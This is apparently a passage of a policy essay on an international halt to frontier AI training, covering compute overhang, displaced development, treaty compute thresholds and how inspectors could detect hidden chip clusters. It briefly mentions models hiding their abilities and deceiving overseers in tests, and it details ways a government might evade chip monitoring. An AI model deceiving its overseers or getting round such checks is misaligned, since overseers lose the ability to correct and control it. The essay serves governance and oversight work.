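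AI Impacts suggests that overhang is rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and talented people leave a banned field, and demand for the field's inputs falls. Supporters of nuclear power, for example, hope that lighter regulation would bring construction costs back to 1960s levels, but they do not expect a sudden jump to where the 1960s trend would have led by now.

But a reader commenting at AI Impacts pointed out that progress in most technologies is limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited mainly by computation, which keeps getting cheaper. A halt might not reduce demand for chips much, since all the proposals would let companies keep running existing models. An overhang is therefore plausible for AI even without a good precedent.

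A jump might also be less dangerous than it sounds. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts. Without a pause, the chance of irreversible loss of control in the model is 75%, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. Gan then adds a 12-month pause in which safety researchers learn nothing.

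This pause lowers the risk by about five percentage points if it comes at the start, because companies resume with more computation and spend less time at each dangerous level. If it begins after about month 13, it raises the risk, because the world lives with a more dangerous model during the pause.

The result depends on the assumption that a step up in ability is equally dangerous whether it takes a month or a year. If rushed steps are more dangerous, as Belrose believes, even the early pause could raise the risk. Nobody has measured how speed affects the danger, and Gan's figures come from an invented scenario.

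Spare chips can also help a country cheat while a halt is in force. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers two rival countries that pause together while their computing power doubles every six months. At the start, the trailing country would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Two years later it would need less than six, so its rival would have less than half as long to notice and respond. Under Gan's assumed costs, the agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months, or after about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

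Overhang is a serious danger if a halt ends all at once, on a fixed date, after years of normal chip production. Belrose accepts that lifting the halt gradually would help, but doubts that politicians would keep to a careful schedule. They would have much less to get wrong if they had capped chip production and slowed research into algorithms from the start.

### Careful developers stop and careless ones continue

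A halt would restrain the companies that care most about safety more than others, because they are the most likely to obey it. Belrose predicts that other developers would rent computers in countries outside the agreement, and that the least cautious researchers would join laboratories there, perhaps remotely. Governments outside the agreement would encourage them in the hope of getting ahead. The first superintelligence might then arrive later than without a halt, but its builders would be less careful.

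A partial halt might stop careful companies while careless ones continue. How much that matters depends on how much safer careful companies can make their systems. If Yudkowsky is right that nobody can yet make a superintelligence safe, a careful company's system would be about as deadly as a careless one's, and a partial halt would at least gain some time. But stopping the careful companies could be a terrible mistake if Amodei is right that good training can produce a safe system. The risk is therefore most worrying for people who are hopeful about alignment, who also have the least reason to want a halt.

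Carlsmith gives an example with made-up numbers, in which the chance of extinction is 50% if one country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the first country stopped alone, the risk would rise by ten percentage points, but if both stopped, it would fall by forty.

Suppose the first country tries for a joint halt, knowing that it will lose the race if the attempt fails. With a one-in-five chance of success, the overall risk is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 60% = 50%, the same as if it had raced and won. Any better chance makes the attempt worthwhile. But if the rival were so careless that its victory would carry a 90% risk, the attempt would need at least an even chance of success.

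The example also shows why a country might keep its side of such an agreement. If it expects its rival to wait, it may prefer to wait too, because rushing would raise its own people's risk of death from 10% to 50%. Carlsmith compares this to a stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by cooperating as long as the others cooperate. By contrast, in a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of an arms race, each side gains by breaking the agreement whatever the other does. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger may rush anyway.

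A rival may also need more time to catch up than the number of months it is behind. In Gan's model of two countries, the trailing country starts six months behind and gets 81% of its early progress by learning from the leader. Once the leader stops, the trailing country has less and less left to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six.

However, in the same model, some domestic safety rules reduce the risk from the leader's own systems but increase the risk for the world. One such rule caps the risk a developer may take each month. It slows the leader most near the end, when the rival can catch up with very capable systems of its own.

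Displacement could happen even if every government signed a halt, because one of them might keep a secret project going. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty with no effective inspections. A secret AI project would have far fewer chips than today's leading companies, but better algorithms could make up for this. Carlsmith calculates that if the computation needed to reach a given capability halves every eight months, a project with 10% of the leader's computation would match a paused leader in just over two years, and a project with 1% in about four and a half.

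Algorithms would probably improve more slowly during a halt because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, although AI systems that do research could speed up progress again. Carlsmith thinks a large coalition that controlled computation could be reasonably confident of preventing world-ending AI for at least a few years, but he is much less confident about decades.

A halt is most likely to push training elsewhere if it is voluntary, or if one country halts while its rivals remain free to buy and use chips. The danger is much smaller if the agreement covers every country with a large stock of AI chips, lets inspectors count the chips, and lowers the limit on training as algorithms improve.

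### Safety research without new frontier models

Safety researchers learn by testing an idea on a real system, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. Belrose argues that a halt would interrupt this process by leaving them with old models. She points to the years before GPT-3's release in 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI system to study and relied on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. In her view, this work achieved little and sometimes misled people. Others thought this too harsh, since some of the early theory had pointed in a useful direction.

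Belrose's objection was stronger in 2023, when a halt would have left researchers studying GPT-4. She found it hard to imagine how that model could be much better aligned. Today's models are far more capable, and a halt now would leave researchers with plenty of bad behaviour to explain.

Researchers could do much of the work on these models without a new frontier training run. For example, they could examine a model's internal calculations to find out why it deceived someone. Belrose herself is hopeful about alignment largely because developers can read and change every number inside a model, which no one can do with a brain.

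A reader of her essay proposed another experiment, in which researchers would train a model to betray others in a simulated world, then measure how much further training it takes to remove the habit. Researchers could also revisit Irving's experience with Sparrow using newer models, to see whether good behaviour now carries over to unfamiliar tasks. They could have a weak model supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a superintelligence.

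Researchers could also use the models to do alignment research. Carlsmith considers this the most important use of the time, because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, while thousands of copies of a model could run experiments day and night. This would take a lot of inference compute, and the researchers would have to be able to trust the results.

None of this would settle Irving's worry about systems that are more capable than the people checking them. The only direct way to settle it is to build such a system. Carlsmith would therefore prefer to restrain development in stages, allowing each new step once developers had met a safety standard for it.

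The value of this research also affects when a halt should begin. Some participants in the 2023 debate favoured waiting until just before AI became dangerous, because researchers would then have the most useful models to study. Astral Codex Ten notes that nobody may recognise that moment. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that delay is also risky because governments may lose the ability to restrain AI at all as hardware spreads, algorithms improve and developers release dangerous models.

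Gan's work suggests that safety research done during a pause matters more than the delay itself. A pause in which nobody learned anything lowered the risk by at most about five percentage points. When the computation freed by a pause went to safety research, the risk fell by 21 to 68 points, depending on how Gan assumed safety research works.

Safety research and ordinary AI research overlap. Belrose calls them "almost inseparable", and one of her examples is training on human feedback, which made language models both better behaved and more useful. A rule against research into better algorithms could easily restrict safety work too. She expects that officials would have to approve experiments one by one, slowing research much as drug approval slows medicine.

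A halt would harm safety research most if it also cut off researchers' access to the strongest existing models or set the training limit too low for useful experiments. It would do little harm, and probably some good, if researchers kept those models, had plenty of computing power to run them, and could get quick decisions on experiments that needed more.

Some supporters of a halt don't expect researchers to solve alignment even during one. Yudkowsky and Soares would rather use the time to make people more intelligent, so that smarter researchers could take over the problem. Carlsmith expects approaches that change the human brain to take more than a decade. Copying a human brain into a computer might eventually be faster, but he cites an estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on it.

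### A halt that cannot be lifted

Matthew Barnett feared that even a halt meant to be short could last for decades. He argued that some moratoria intended as temporary have become permanent, including those on above-ground nuclear tests and several on genetic engineering. Nuclear power regulators became so strict that companies almost stopped building plants.

AI Impacts gives a political reason for this pattern. When a ban comes up for renewal, the people who won it are still there, while the industry that opposed it has less money and influence.

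Some bans do end. In 1974, scientists in the United States stopped experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. The following year, scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on safety guidelines, and most of the work resumed under strict rules.

An AI halt would be harder to end in this way because researchers don't know what evidence would show that a superintelligence was safe. The 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for broad scientific consensus, which a few determined doubters could prevent for a very long time. Carlsmith warns against standards as high as formal proof or near-total agreement, because waiting also has risks.

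A halt could make extinction more likely because something else might kill everyone in the meantime. Carlsmith assumes, for illustration, that dangers such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war carry a 0.1% chance of existential catastrophe each year, and that a safe superintelligence would remove them. An extra year of halt is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. A ten-year halt would add about one percentage point of risk from other dangers, which is worth accepting if the risk from AI is 10% or more and researchers are making progress on reducing it. A fifty-year halt would add about five, and the benefit of each extra year would probably have shrunk by then.

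Astral Codex Ten is much gloomier. It puts the chance of AI destroying the world at about 20%, but the chance that, without AI, people end up dead or in severe decline within a century at more than 50%. The second figure includes social and economic decay as well as extinction, so the two are not directly comparable.

A long halt would also need increasingly strict enforcement. Suppose again that the computation needed for a given result halves every eight months. After ten years, a developer could match Grok 4 with about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, could complete that training run in about four weeks at 40% of peak speed. If halving took 14 months instead, the same chips would need more than six years. At either rate, the computation limit would have to keep falling, and governments would eventually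 be policing ordinary computers and the work of individual researchers.

Carlsmith finds this kind of surveillance much more frightening than controls on large data centres. He also sees a problem with letting development restart. Within one country, a regulator can judge whether a new AI system is safe without building AI, much as aviation officials certify aircraft they did not design. Rival countries have no regulator neutral enough to do this. An American company would have to show its methods to inspectors who might pass them on to China, where a secret project could use them.

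Governments could avoid the problem by sharing everything in one joint project, or by letting one dominant country decide for everyone. But either arrangement would give a very small group control of the most powerful AI. This concentration of power is Carlsmith's most important worry about a halt, though he notes that uncontrolled development could concentrate power too.

Belrose thinks the danger of a permanent worldwide tyranny is reason enough to oppose even a global halt that worked. That danger does not by itself show that a halt would make extinction more likely, because tyranny is not extinction. War is a more direct danger. Yudkowsky has said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could lead to a war that killed far more people than it saved.

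Astral Codex Ten doubts that a halt would ever lead to a world dictatorship, because treaties usually fail by being too weak and most people would stop supporting a halt once it affected their laptops. This argument is persuasive, but it implies that a very long halt would probably collapse, which could release any overhang all at once. Barnett saw both dictatorship and collapse as possible, and thought they counted against most kinds of halt, although he was willing to consider a licensing system.

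The dangers of permanence are greatest for a halt that has no realistic conditions for ending and depends on controlling research everywhere. They are much smaller for one that lasts a few years, expires unless governments renew it, and restricts only large clusters of chips. But if Yudkowsky is right that the safety work could take 30 years or more, a halt short enough to avoid these dangers would end long before that work was finished.

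## Where would the line between allowed and forbidden training be drawn?

A worldwide halt needs a rule for deciding whether a training run is legal before it starts. Most proposals use a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which governments would monitor, license or forbid a run. Developers choose the number of chips and the length of a run in advance, so an inspector can calculate the total computation before the run starts. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models' abilities directly, but they propose limiting computation instead because no one can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

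Computation is a crude substitute, since two runs that use the same amount can produce very different models, but people can agree on how to count it. Al Ramiah and colleagues considered other measures, such as the speed of a cluster's memory and of the links between its chips, but decided that these were too complicated and variable to trigger a pause. Arms control treaties have used simple numbers for similar reasons. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, which left less to argue about than a ban on "large" tests would have.

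### The limits in the draft treaty

The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted in November 2025 has three limits:

- Governments would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would need permission, and inspectors would monitor the run.
- Governments would forbid post-training above 10²³ FLOP, a limit aimed mainly at models that already exist.

The highest limit is slightly below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the state of the art in August 2025. Scher and colleagues did not expect models trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP to be dangerous with the algorithms of the time, and they wanted some margin in case algorithms improved.

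The threshold of 10²² operations is meant to keep hobbyists from crossing the line by accident. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster the treaty would leave unmonitored, would take about a week to perform that many operations at full speed, or 18 days at 40% of full speed. At the slower rate, the same cluster would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.

The limit on post-training covers models that already exist. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. Governments can't stop people from running these models, but they could stop people from making large changes to them.

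To get permission for a medium-sized run, the developer would have to show officials all its code and data and use only methods from an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector would both have to agree in writing, at the site, before training began. Officials could ask for copies of the partly trained model and stop the run if the model's abilities worried them. They could also grant exceptions, even above 10²⁴, for work such as medicine, self-driving cars and safety testing.

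Chips can do more operations per second if each operation uses fewer digits. The draft also closes this easy way around the limits by having officials count each lower-precision operation in full.

### Other proposals allow up to a thousand times more

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that only four set a limit. The two highest limits come from *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti of ControlAI and others, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. In *Taking control*, a paper addressed to Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2025) had earlier recommended a lower limit of 10²⁴, which he described as around the size of ChatGPT.

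| Proposal | Forbidden above | Monitored or licensed above | Known models over the forbidden limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP (10²³ for post-training) | 10²² FLOP | 50 to 100 by mid-2025, including DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4 and Grok 4 |
| Miotti, *Taking control* | 10²⁴ FLOP | A lower limit, with no figure | The same |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | No figure | About 30 by 2025, including GPT-4, Llama 3.1-405B, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 |
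| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | None |

The count of about 30 models comes from MIRI, which notes that GPT-4 was the first to pass 10²⁵. The third row may overstate how strict that proposal is. Koopmanschap and Barten list 10²⁵ as the threshold for an outright ban, but Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as an example of a ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny".

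A limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is twice the compute used to train Grok 4, so it would not have stopped any model whose training compute is publicly known. It could still affect the next generation, since the Colossus 2 data centre could reach it in about 19 days at 40% of peak speed. *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* also limit processing speed. The first sets the limit at 10¹⁹ operations per second, or about 10,000 H100s, and the second at 10²⁰, or about 100,000. At the lower speed, a run would need more than three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, so in practice the speed limit would restrict developers before the limit on total compute did.

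None of these numbers is based on evidence about where the danger begins, because no such evidence exists. People who choose 10²⁴ want the limit to be well below the danger even if they have badly misjudged where it begins, and they accept that every leading developer would have to stop training new frontier models. A limit of 10²⁷ would let most of the industry continue under licence, but it would leave much less room for error.

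### How better algorithms weaken a limit

As algorithms improve, a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. The time before a run at the limit can do what a larger run does today is:

years = log(larger run ÷ limit) ÷ log(yearly gain in efficiency)

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, 20 times the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, a run at the limit would achieve what a run of GPT-4's size achieves now in about 2.7 years (log 20 ÷ log 3). If efficiency grows sixfold each year, this would take about 1.7 years.

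| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP matches a run of GPT-4's size | Years until it matches a run of Grok 4's size | Limit that would be equally strict after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 4.3 | 9.0 | 3 × 10²² FLOP |
| 3-fold | 2.7 | 5.7 | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 6-fold | 1.7 | 3.5 | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP |
| 10-fold | 1.3 | 2.7 | 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The middle columns compare only amounts of computation, so they don't account for better algorithms. Nobody thinks GPT-4 could kill everyone, but a training run of the same size with today's algorithms would produce a much better model. DeepSeek-V3 was close to the best models of August 2025 with about a seventh of GPT-4's computation.

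Scher and colleagues use a figure of threefold a year for algorithmic progress, which is close to the eight-month halving time that Carlsmith cites. Their figure covers only pretraining. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Anthropic has informally estimated that better post-training adds another factor of three, which would bring the total to about ninefold a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of ability. They used it to estimate how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. Their estimates were higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

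The size of the run may explain part of the disagreement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) starts from an earlier estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient in a decade, or about 2.7 times a year. It finds that the gain could be as little as 20-fold, or 1.35 times a year, for a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP. In large runs, 72% of the measured progress (on a logarithmic scale) came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which nearly all of today's language models use. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data.

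If future inventions follow the same pattern, small runs will benefit from them less than assumed in the table, and a low limit will last longer. But I would not count on much extra time at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is a hundred million times 10¹⁶.

Progress that comes in a few large jumps is also hard to plan for. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed for the same performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. A limit that fell by two-thirds every January could be too strict for years and then, after one invention, far too lax.

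### Lowering the limit

One remedy is to lower the limit as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues chose 10²⁴ FLOP for the algorithms of mid-2025. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, an equally strict limit one year later would have been about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Under their draft, the head of the treaty's technical body could change the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

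Officials would also need a way to choose the new limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest giving models a broad set of ability tests. If a model matched the previous best despite being trained with less computation, officials would know that the limit had become too loose. This is easier than testing for danger, because officials can use ordinary tests to see that a small training run now produces a model as capable as a large run once did, even if nobody knows whether either model is dangerous.

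But the limit can't keep falling forever. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden computers to fail first as the limit falls, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. With a threefold yearly gain, the limit would have to fall to 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years to stay equally strict, and sixteen H100s could complete a run of that size in about a week. With a sixfold gain, a single H100 could reach the limit in less than four days. Better chips would shorten both runs. Eventually governments would have to monitor home computers too, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong even if it were possible.

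### Restricting research

Their other remedy is to slow the improvement itself. Governments would restrict research into training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. They would also restrict work on better AI chips and on ways to spread a training run across many small sites. Officials would allow some research under supervision and prohibit the rest. Nobody could fund, publish or teach prohibited research, but work on specific applications such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis would remain legal.

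To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where former AI researchers worked, and place auditors in organisations that might be doing forbidden work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, and that perhaps a few hundred people are critical to frontier development. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. From 1994, an international centre did this for Soviet nuclear scientists, to keep them from selling their skills to countries that wanted a bomb.

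Restricting research could have a large benefit. If it cut the yearly gain in training efficiency from threefold to 1.5-fold, it would take 7.4 years instead of 2.7 before a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could match a run of GPT-4's size. But the 1.5-fold rate is hypothetical, and Koopmanschap and Barten leave the real effect of a research ban to future work.

A ban might well fail, because developing ideas takes much less equipment than training runs do. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions more know the basics. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers could develop a different approach to AI without anyone noticing. But if most of the gain from new algorithms appears only in large runs, people limited to small ones would struggle to find out which of their ideas worked.

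Officials would also have trouble deciding what to forbid. The draft permits research on AI for scientific discovery, for example, but a system that could make discoveries in every science would be hard to distinguish from general-purpose AI. A training method invented for medical images might work just as well on text. As Belrose warned, a strict official could easily stop safety work too.

A ban on publishing would also face legal challenges. In the United States, a 1946 law makes certain information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. The Supreme Court has never decided whether this violates freedom of speech. It might have in 1979, when the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing the "secret" of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case.

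Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it as the only way to make the limit last, and the arithmetic supports that claim. Without restrictions on research, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP might prevent models as large as today's largest known ones for three to nine years, and governments would spend the later years searching for ever smaller computers.

### Gaining ability below the limit

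Developers could also improve their models through post-training, without a large run or a new algorithm. The draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP is 0.02% of what xAI used to train Grok 4, but a small amount of further training can change a model's behaviour considerably, for instance by making it better at hacking.

Officials would have to add up the computation used in successive runs on the same model. Otherwise a developer could do ten runs of just under 10²² FLOP each, none large enough to need permission, and use nearly 10²³ FLOP in total. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe a possible defence, in which each chip issues a secure receipt for its calculations. Inspectors could follow the receipts back to the start of training and add up the calculations they record. Chips that can do this do not exist yet and would take several years to develop.

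Another way is distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate a large one by learning from its answers to many questions. This takes far less computation than learning the same skills from scratch, and a simple count of the computation used to train the small model leaves out what was used to train the large one. Many large models would still be available to imitate during a halt.

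Distillation mostly spreads abilities that already exist, because the small model rarely becomes much better than its teacher. It is therefore a bigger problem for controlling misuse than for preventing superintelligence. The draft treaty would let inspectors see all the training data for runs above 10²² FLOP and refuse to approve data written by a larger model. Below that threshold, developers would not have to show inspectors anything.

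Heavy use of inference is the most serious of these gaps. A model often does better if it can work on a problem for longer, or if many copies try it and compare their answers, and none of this counts towards a limit on training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is already dangerous to run, governments would have to control inference as well, which would require more intrusive inspections. It is fairly easy to tell whether a data centre is training a new model, but much harder to tell whether an old model is helping a chemist or designing its own successor.

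They thought they could leave this problem aside because the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. That assumption is weaker now that Pachocki expects progress to continue into recursive self-improvement. If existing models can find better algorithms on their own, limiting training would also require limiting what those models may work on.

### Drawing the line at dangerous abilities

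All these problems arise because computation is only a proxy for dangerous abilities. In principle, governments could forbid models with particular abilities, such as escaping from human control, however much computation their developers had used. Such a rule would not weaken as algorithms improved, and it would cover gains from post-training and inference. It would also allow harmless large models.

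Dangerous abilities are hard to measure. Miotti argues that testing for them would require a complete list of the abilities and of the situations in which they could do harm, along with a reliable test for each. None of these exists, and people often discover what a model can do long after millions have started using it. A model might also hide its abilities, since some models have deceived their overseers in laboratory tests.

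Superintelligence is especially hard to test for. Scher and colleagues define it as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and nobody can safely test that ability directly. Officials would have to infer the danger from less dangerous abilities, and they could do so only once the model existed.

A general score would be easier to measure than a list of dangers. Ho and colleagues built a scale that predicts fairly well how long a task a model can complete, measured by the time it would take a person. But a single score doesn't show which skills a model is unusually good at. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a programming test than their overall scores suggested, and worse on a test that involved images. Programming is one of the skills a model would need to improve its successors, which is the most important danger to prevent, and a developer could build a model that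 was dangerous in this way while staying under a limit on the overall score. The scale also doesn't show what that limit should be.

Miotti would instead make developers prove that a system is safe before they build it, much as nuclear regulators require evidence that a reactor's risk is below a set level. He concedes that AI experts do not know how to prove this. Until they do, his rule would in effect ban any run large enough to require proof, and governments would still have to decide which runs those were by the amount of computation used. Amodei and Pachocki have proposed checkpoints based on measured abilities, which would allow development to continue between tests.

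## How could a forbidden training run be detected?

A training run can't be seen from outside the building, but a large one needs thousands of chips, which can be counted. Most plans for verification (checking that the parties to an agreement are keeping it) therefore track AI chips from the factory to the data centre and then examine what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered searching for secret data centres instead and thought it less reliable. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, few of which are likely to hold AI chips, and developers are learning to spread one run over several sites. The most advanced AI chips, by contrast, come from fewer than 20 factories.

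Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a government willing to spend billions of dollars to evade the checks. They do not expect any single check to stop it, so they aim to combine enough of them to make cheating far harder, for example by making a forbidden run take more than 100 times as long.

### Watching the factories

Chip production is the easiest stage to monitor. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and probably only two or three plants can run the process used to make most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) supply the fast memory that AI chips need.

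Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, inspectors would track every new AI chip from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly to its installation in a declared data centre. Any plant where they could not do this would have to stop making AI chips. The United States and China would also have to approve every sale of chip-making machinery, even to another treaty member, because a country might join, build its own supply chain and then leave.

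Inspectors have checked what leaves factories before. A 1987 missile treaty let American and Soviet inspectors monitor the gates of each other's former missile plants, where they could weigh and sometimes X-ray large vehicles as they left. Inspectors looking for AI chips would have to examine the chips themselves, because the outside of a lorry doesn't reveal what the chips inside do. They would recognise an AI chip by its large, fast memory and its circuits for multiplying matrices. Taiwan's unusual diplomatic position need not prevent inspections there. Taiwan isn't a party to the main nuclear treaty, but it accepts nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

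A second chip supply chain could defeat this kind of monitoring. China already makes some notable AI chips, so inspectors would need access to its plants too. A secret plant for frontier chips is not feasible today, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect secret plants to become more feasible if the training limit falls so low that simpler chips are enough to exceed it. Such a plant would still be larger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

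### Chips already sold

Companies had bought millions of AI chips before anyone proposed tracking them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI data in which 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips have a known corporate owner. Chinese owners hold about 1.1 million of the others, and smaller companies and unknown owners hold the remaining 3.4 million. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for.

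An inspector can't locate chips from the owner's name alone. Using public sources, Epoch has located the buildings that house only about 15% of the chips, although it was looking just for the largest sites.

Smuggled chips are even harder to find, because they may leave no sales record. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. *The Closing Window* reports that in March 2026 prosecutors charged a technology company's co-founder with diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

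Scher and colleagues argue that old chips will still matter after new ones greatly outnumber them, because the danger depends on how many unmonitored chips exist, not on their share of the total. Their draft would therefore give each government 120 days to register every sizeable cluster, with its location and the chips' serial numbers where available, and to move the chips into facilities open to inspection. Governments would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so that nobody could hide working chips by reporting them as broken.

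Owners would keep their property and could use it remotely, as cloud computing customers already do. Governments could also offer to buy chips, subsidise electricity at monitored sites, and have police pose as black-market dealers. These methods should work well on companies and universities, but much less well if the government filling in the register is hiding the chips.

### Why the limit is sixteen chips

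An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, so the 16 that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵. Their owner could secretly complete a run large enough to need permission (10²² operations) in 18 days, but a run of the forbidden size, which is a hundred times larger, would take about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate about a week and two years, because they assume that the chips run at 50% of their peak and use 8-bit numbers, which an H100 can process twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones.

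Larger clusters are far quicker. The times and totals below use the same 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. The registration dates come from a timetable by Scher and colleagues, and most of the outward signs come from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100s in one place | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Total after six months | Registered by | Signs from outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 1.0 × 10²³ FLOP | Year 2 | None |
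| 100 | 9.5 months | 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP | Day 100 | None; fits in a 12-metre container |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Day 10 | Cooling units like a hospital's |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Day 10 | Possibly cooling towers |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Day 1 | Cooling towers on a small building |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Day 1 | Large power lines |

A hidden cluster of 5,000 chips would exceed the draft treaty's limit in less than a week. In six months it could perform about one and a half times the computation used to train GPT-4, or ten times that used for DeepSeek-V3. This is about 6% of Grok 4's total, but if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, about two and a half years of progress would let a run of that size match Grok 4's. At 2025 prices the chips would cost roughly $160 million, which many governments and companies could afford.

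The registration timetable also leaves gaps. A cluster of 900 chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, but it could stay off the register until day 100. The treaty text allows 120 days for every cluster above 16 chips, but under the timetable the search for the smallest ones is expected to take up to two years.

### Searching for a hidden cluster

Satellites can detect data centres mainly by their cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s use about 10 megawatts, nearly all of which becomes heat, and they can fit in a building of only 2,000 square metres. Cooling towers on a building that small are suspicious, since only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one. But a thousand chips can be cooled by the kind of units found on supermarkets and hotels.

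Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test of a program, built by the researcher Joshua Clymer, that classifies satellite images. It recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. They admit that their estimate of what satellites can find rests on this one piece of public research, and that intelligence agencies may do better. A cluster of 5,000 chips draws around 5 megawatts, and nobody outside those agencies can say how reliably a search would find one that small.

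Electricity records help in much the same way. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, while most commercial buildings use less at night. But aluminium smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, and a government could hide chips inside one. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter. A cluster of 100 chips draws no more power than an ordinary mid-sized business, and there are millions of those.

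All these figures are for owners who aren't trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a deliberately concealed facility of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

Satellites and power data can only help identify suspicious sites, so inspectors would then have to go inside. The draft treaty provides for "challenge inspections", in which a country must open a suspected site within 24 hours. In the meantime, outside officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year, while about 1,300 to 30,000 known data centres worldwide have room for 1,000 H100s, so inspectors would need good information before using one.

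Challenge inspections have a worse weakness because every member of the treaty's executive council must approve each one. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either country could veto a search of its own territory, though a veto would look suspicious.

Chips might one day report their own location. A chip would answer timed signals from servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly how far it was from each server. It would sign each answer with a key, a secret number stored inside the chip. Anyone who extracted the key could have a different machine answer from somewhere else. Nvidia's H100 has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that the key would be secure against a leading intelligence agency.

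A 2024 estimate put a secure version at least two years away. A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress and expected it to take another two to five years. Adding a small secure processor to existing chips, inside a case that destroys the chip if opened, might be quicker. Scher and Thiergart estimate one or two years to develop this and another year to install it widely, but technicians would need physical access to the chips. The methods that work now are human inspectors, cameras and tamper-evident seals. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals at nuclear sites.

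### Telling training from inference

Once inspectors have found the chips, they still need to tell permitted inference from forbidden training, without seeing users' conversations or military secrets.

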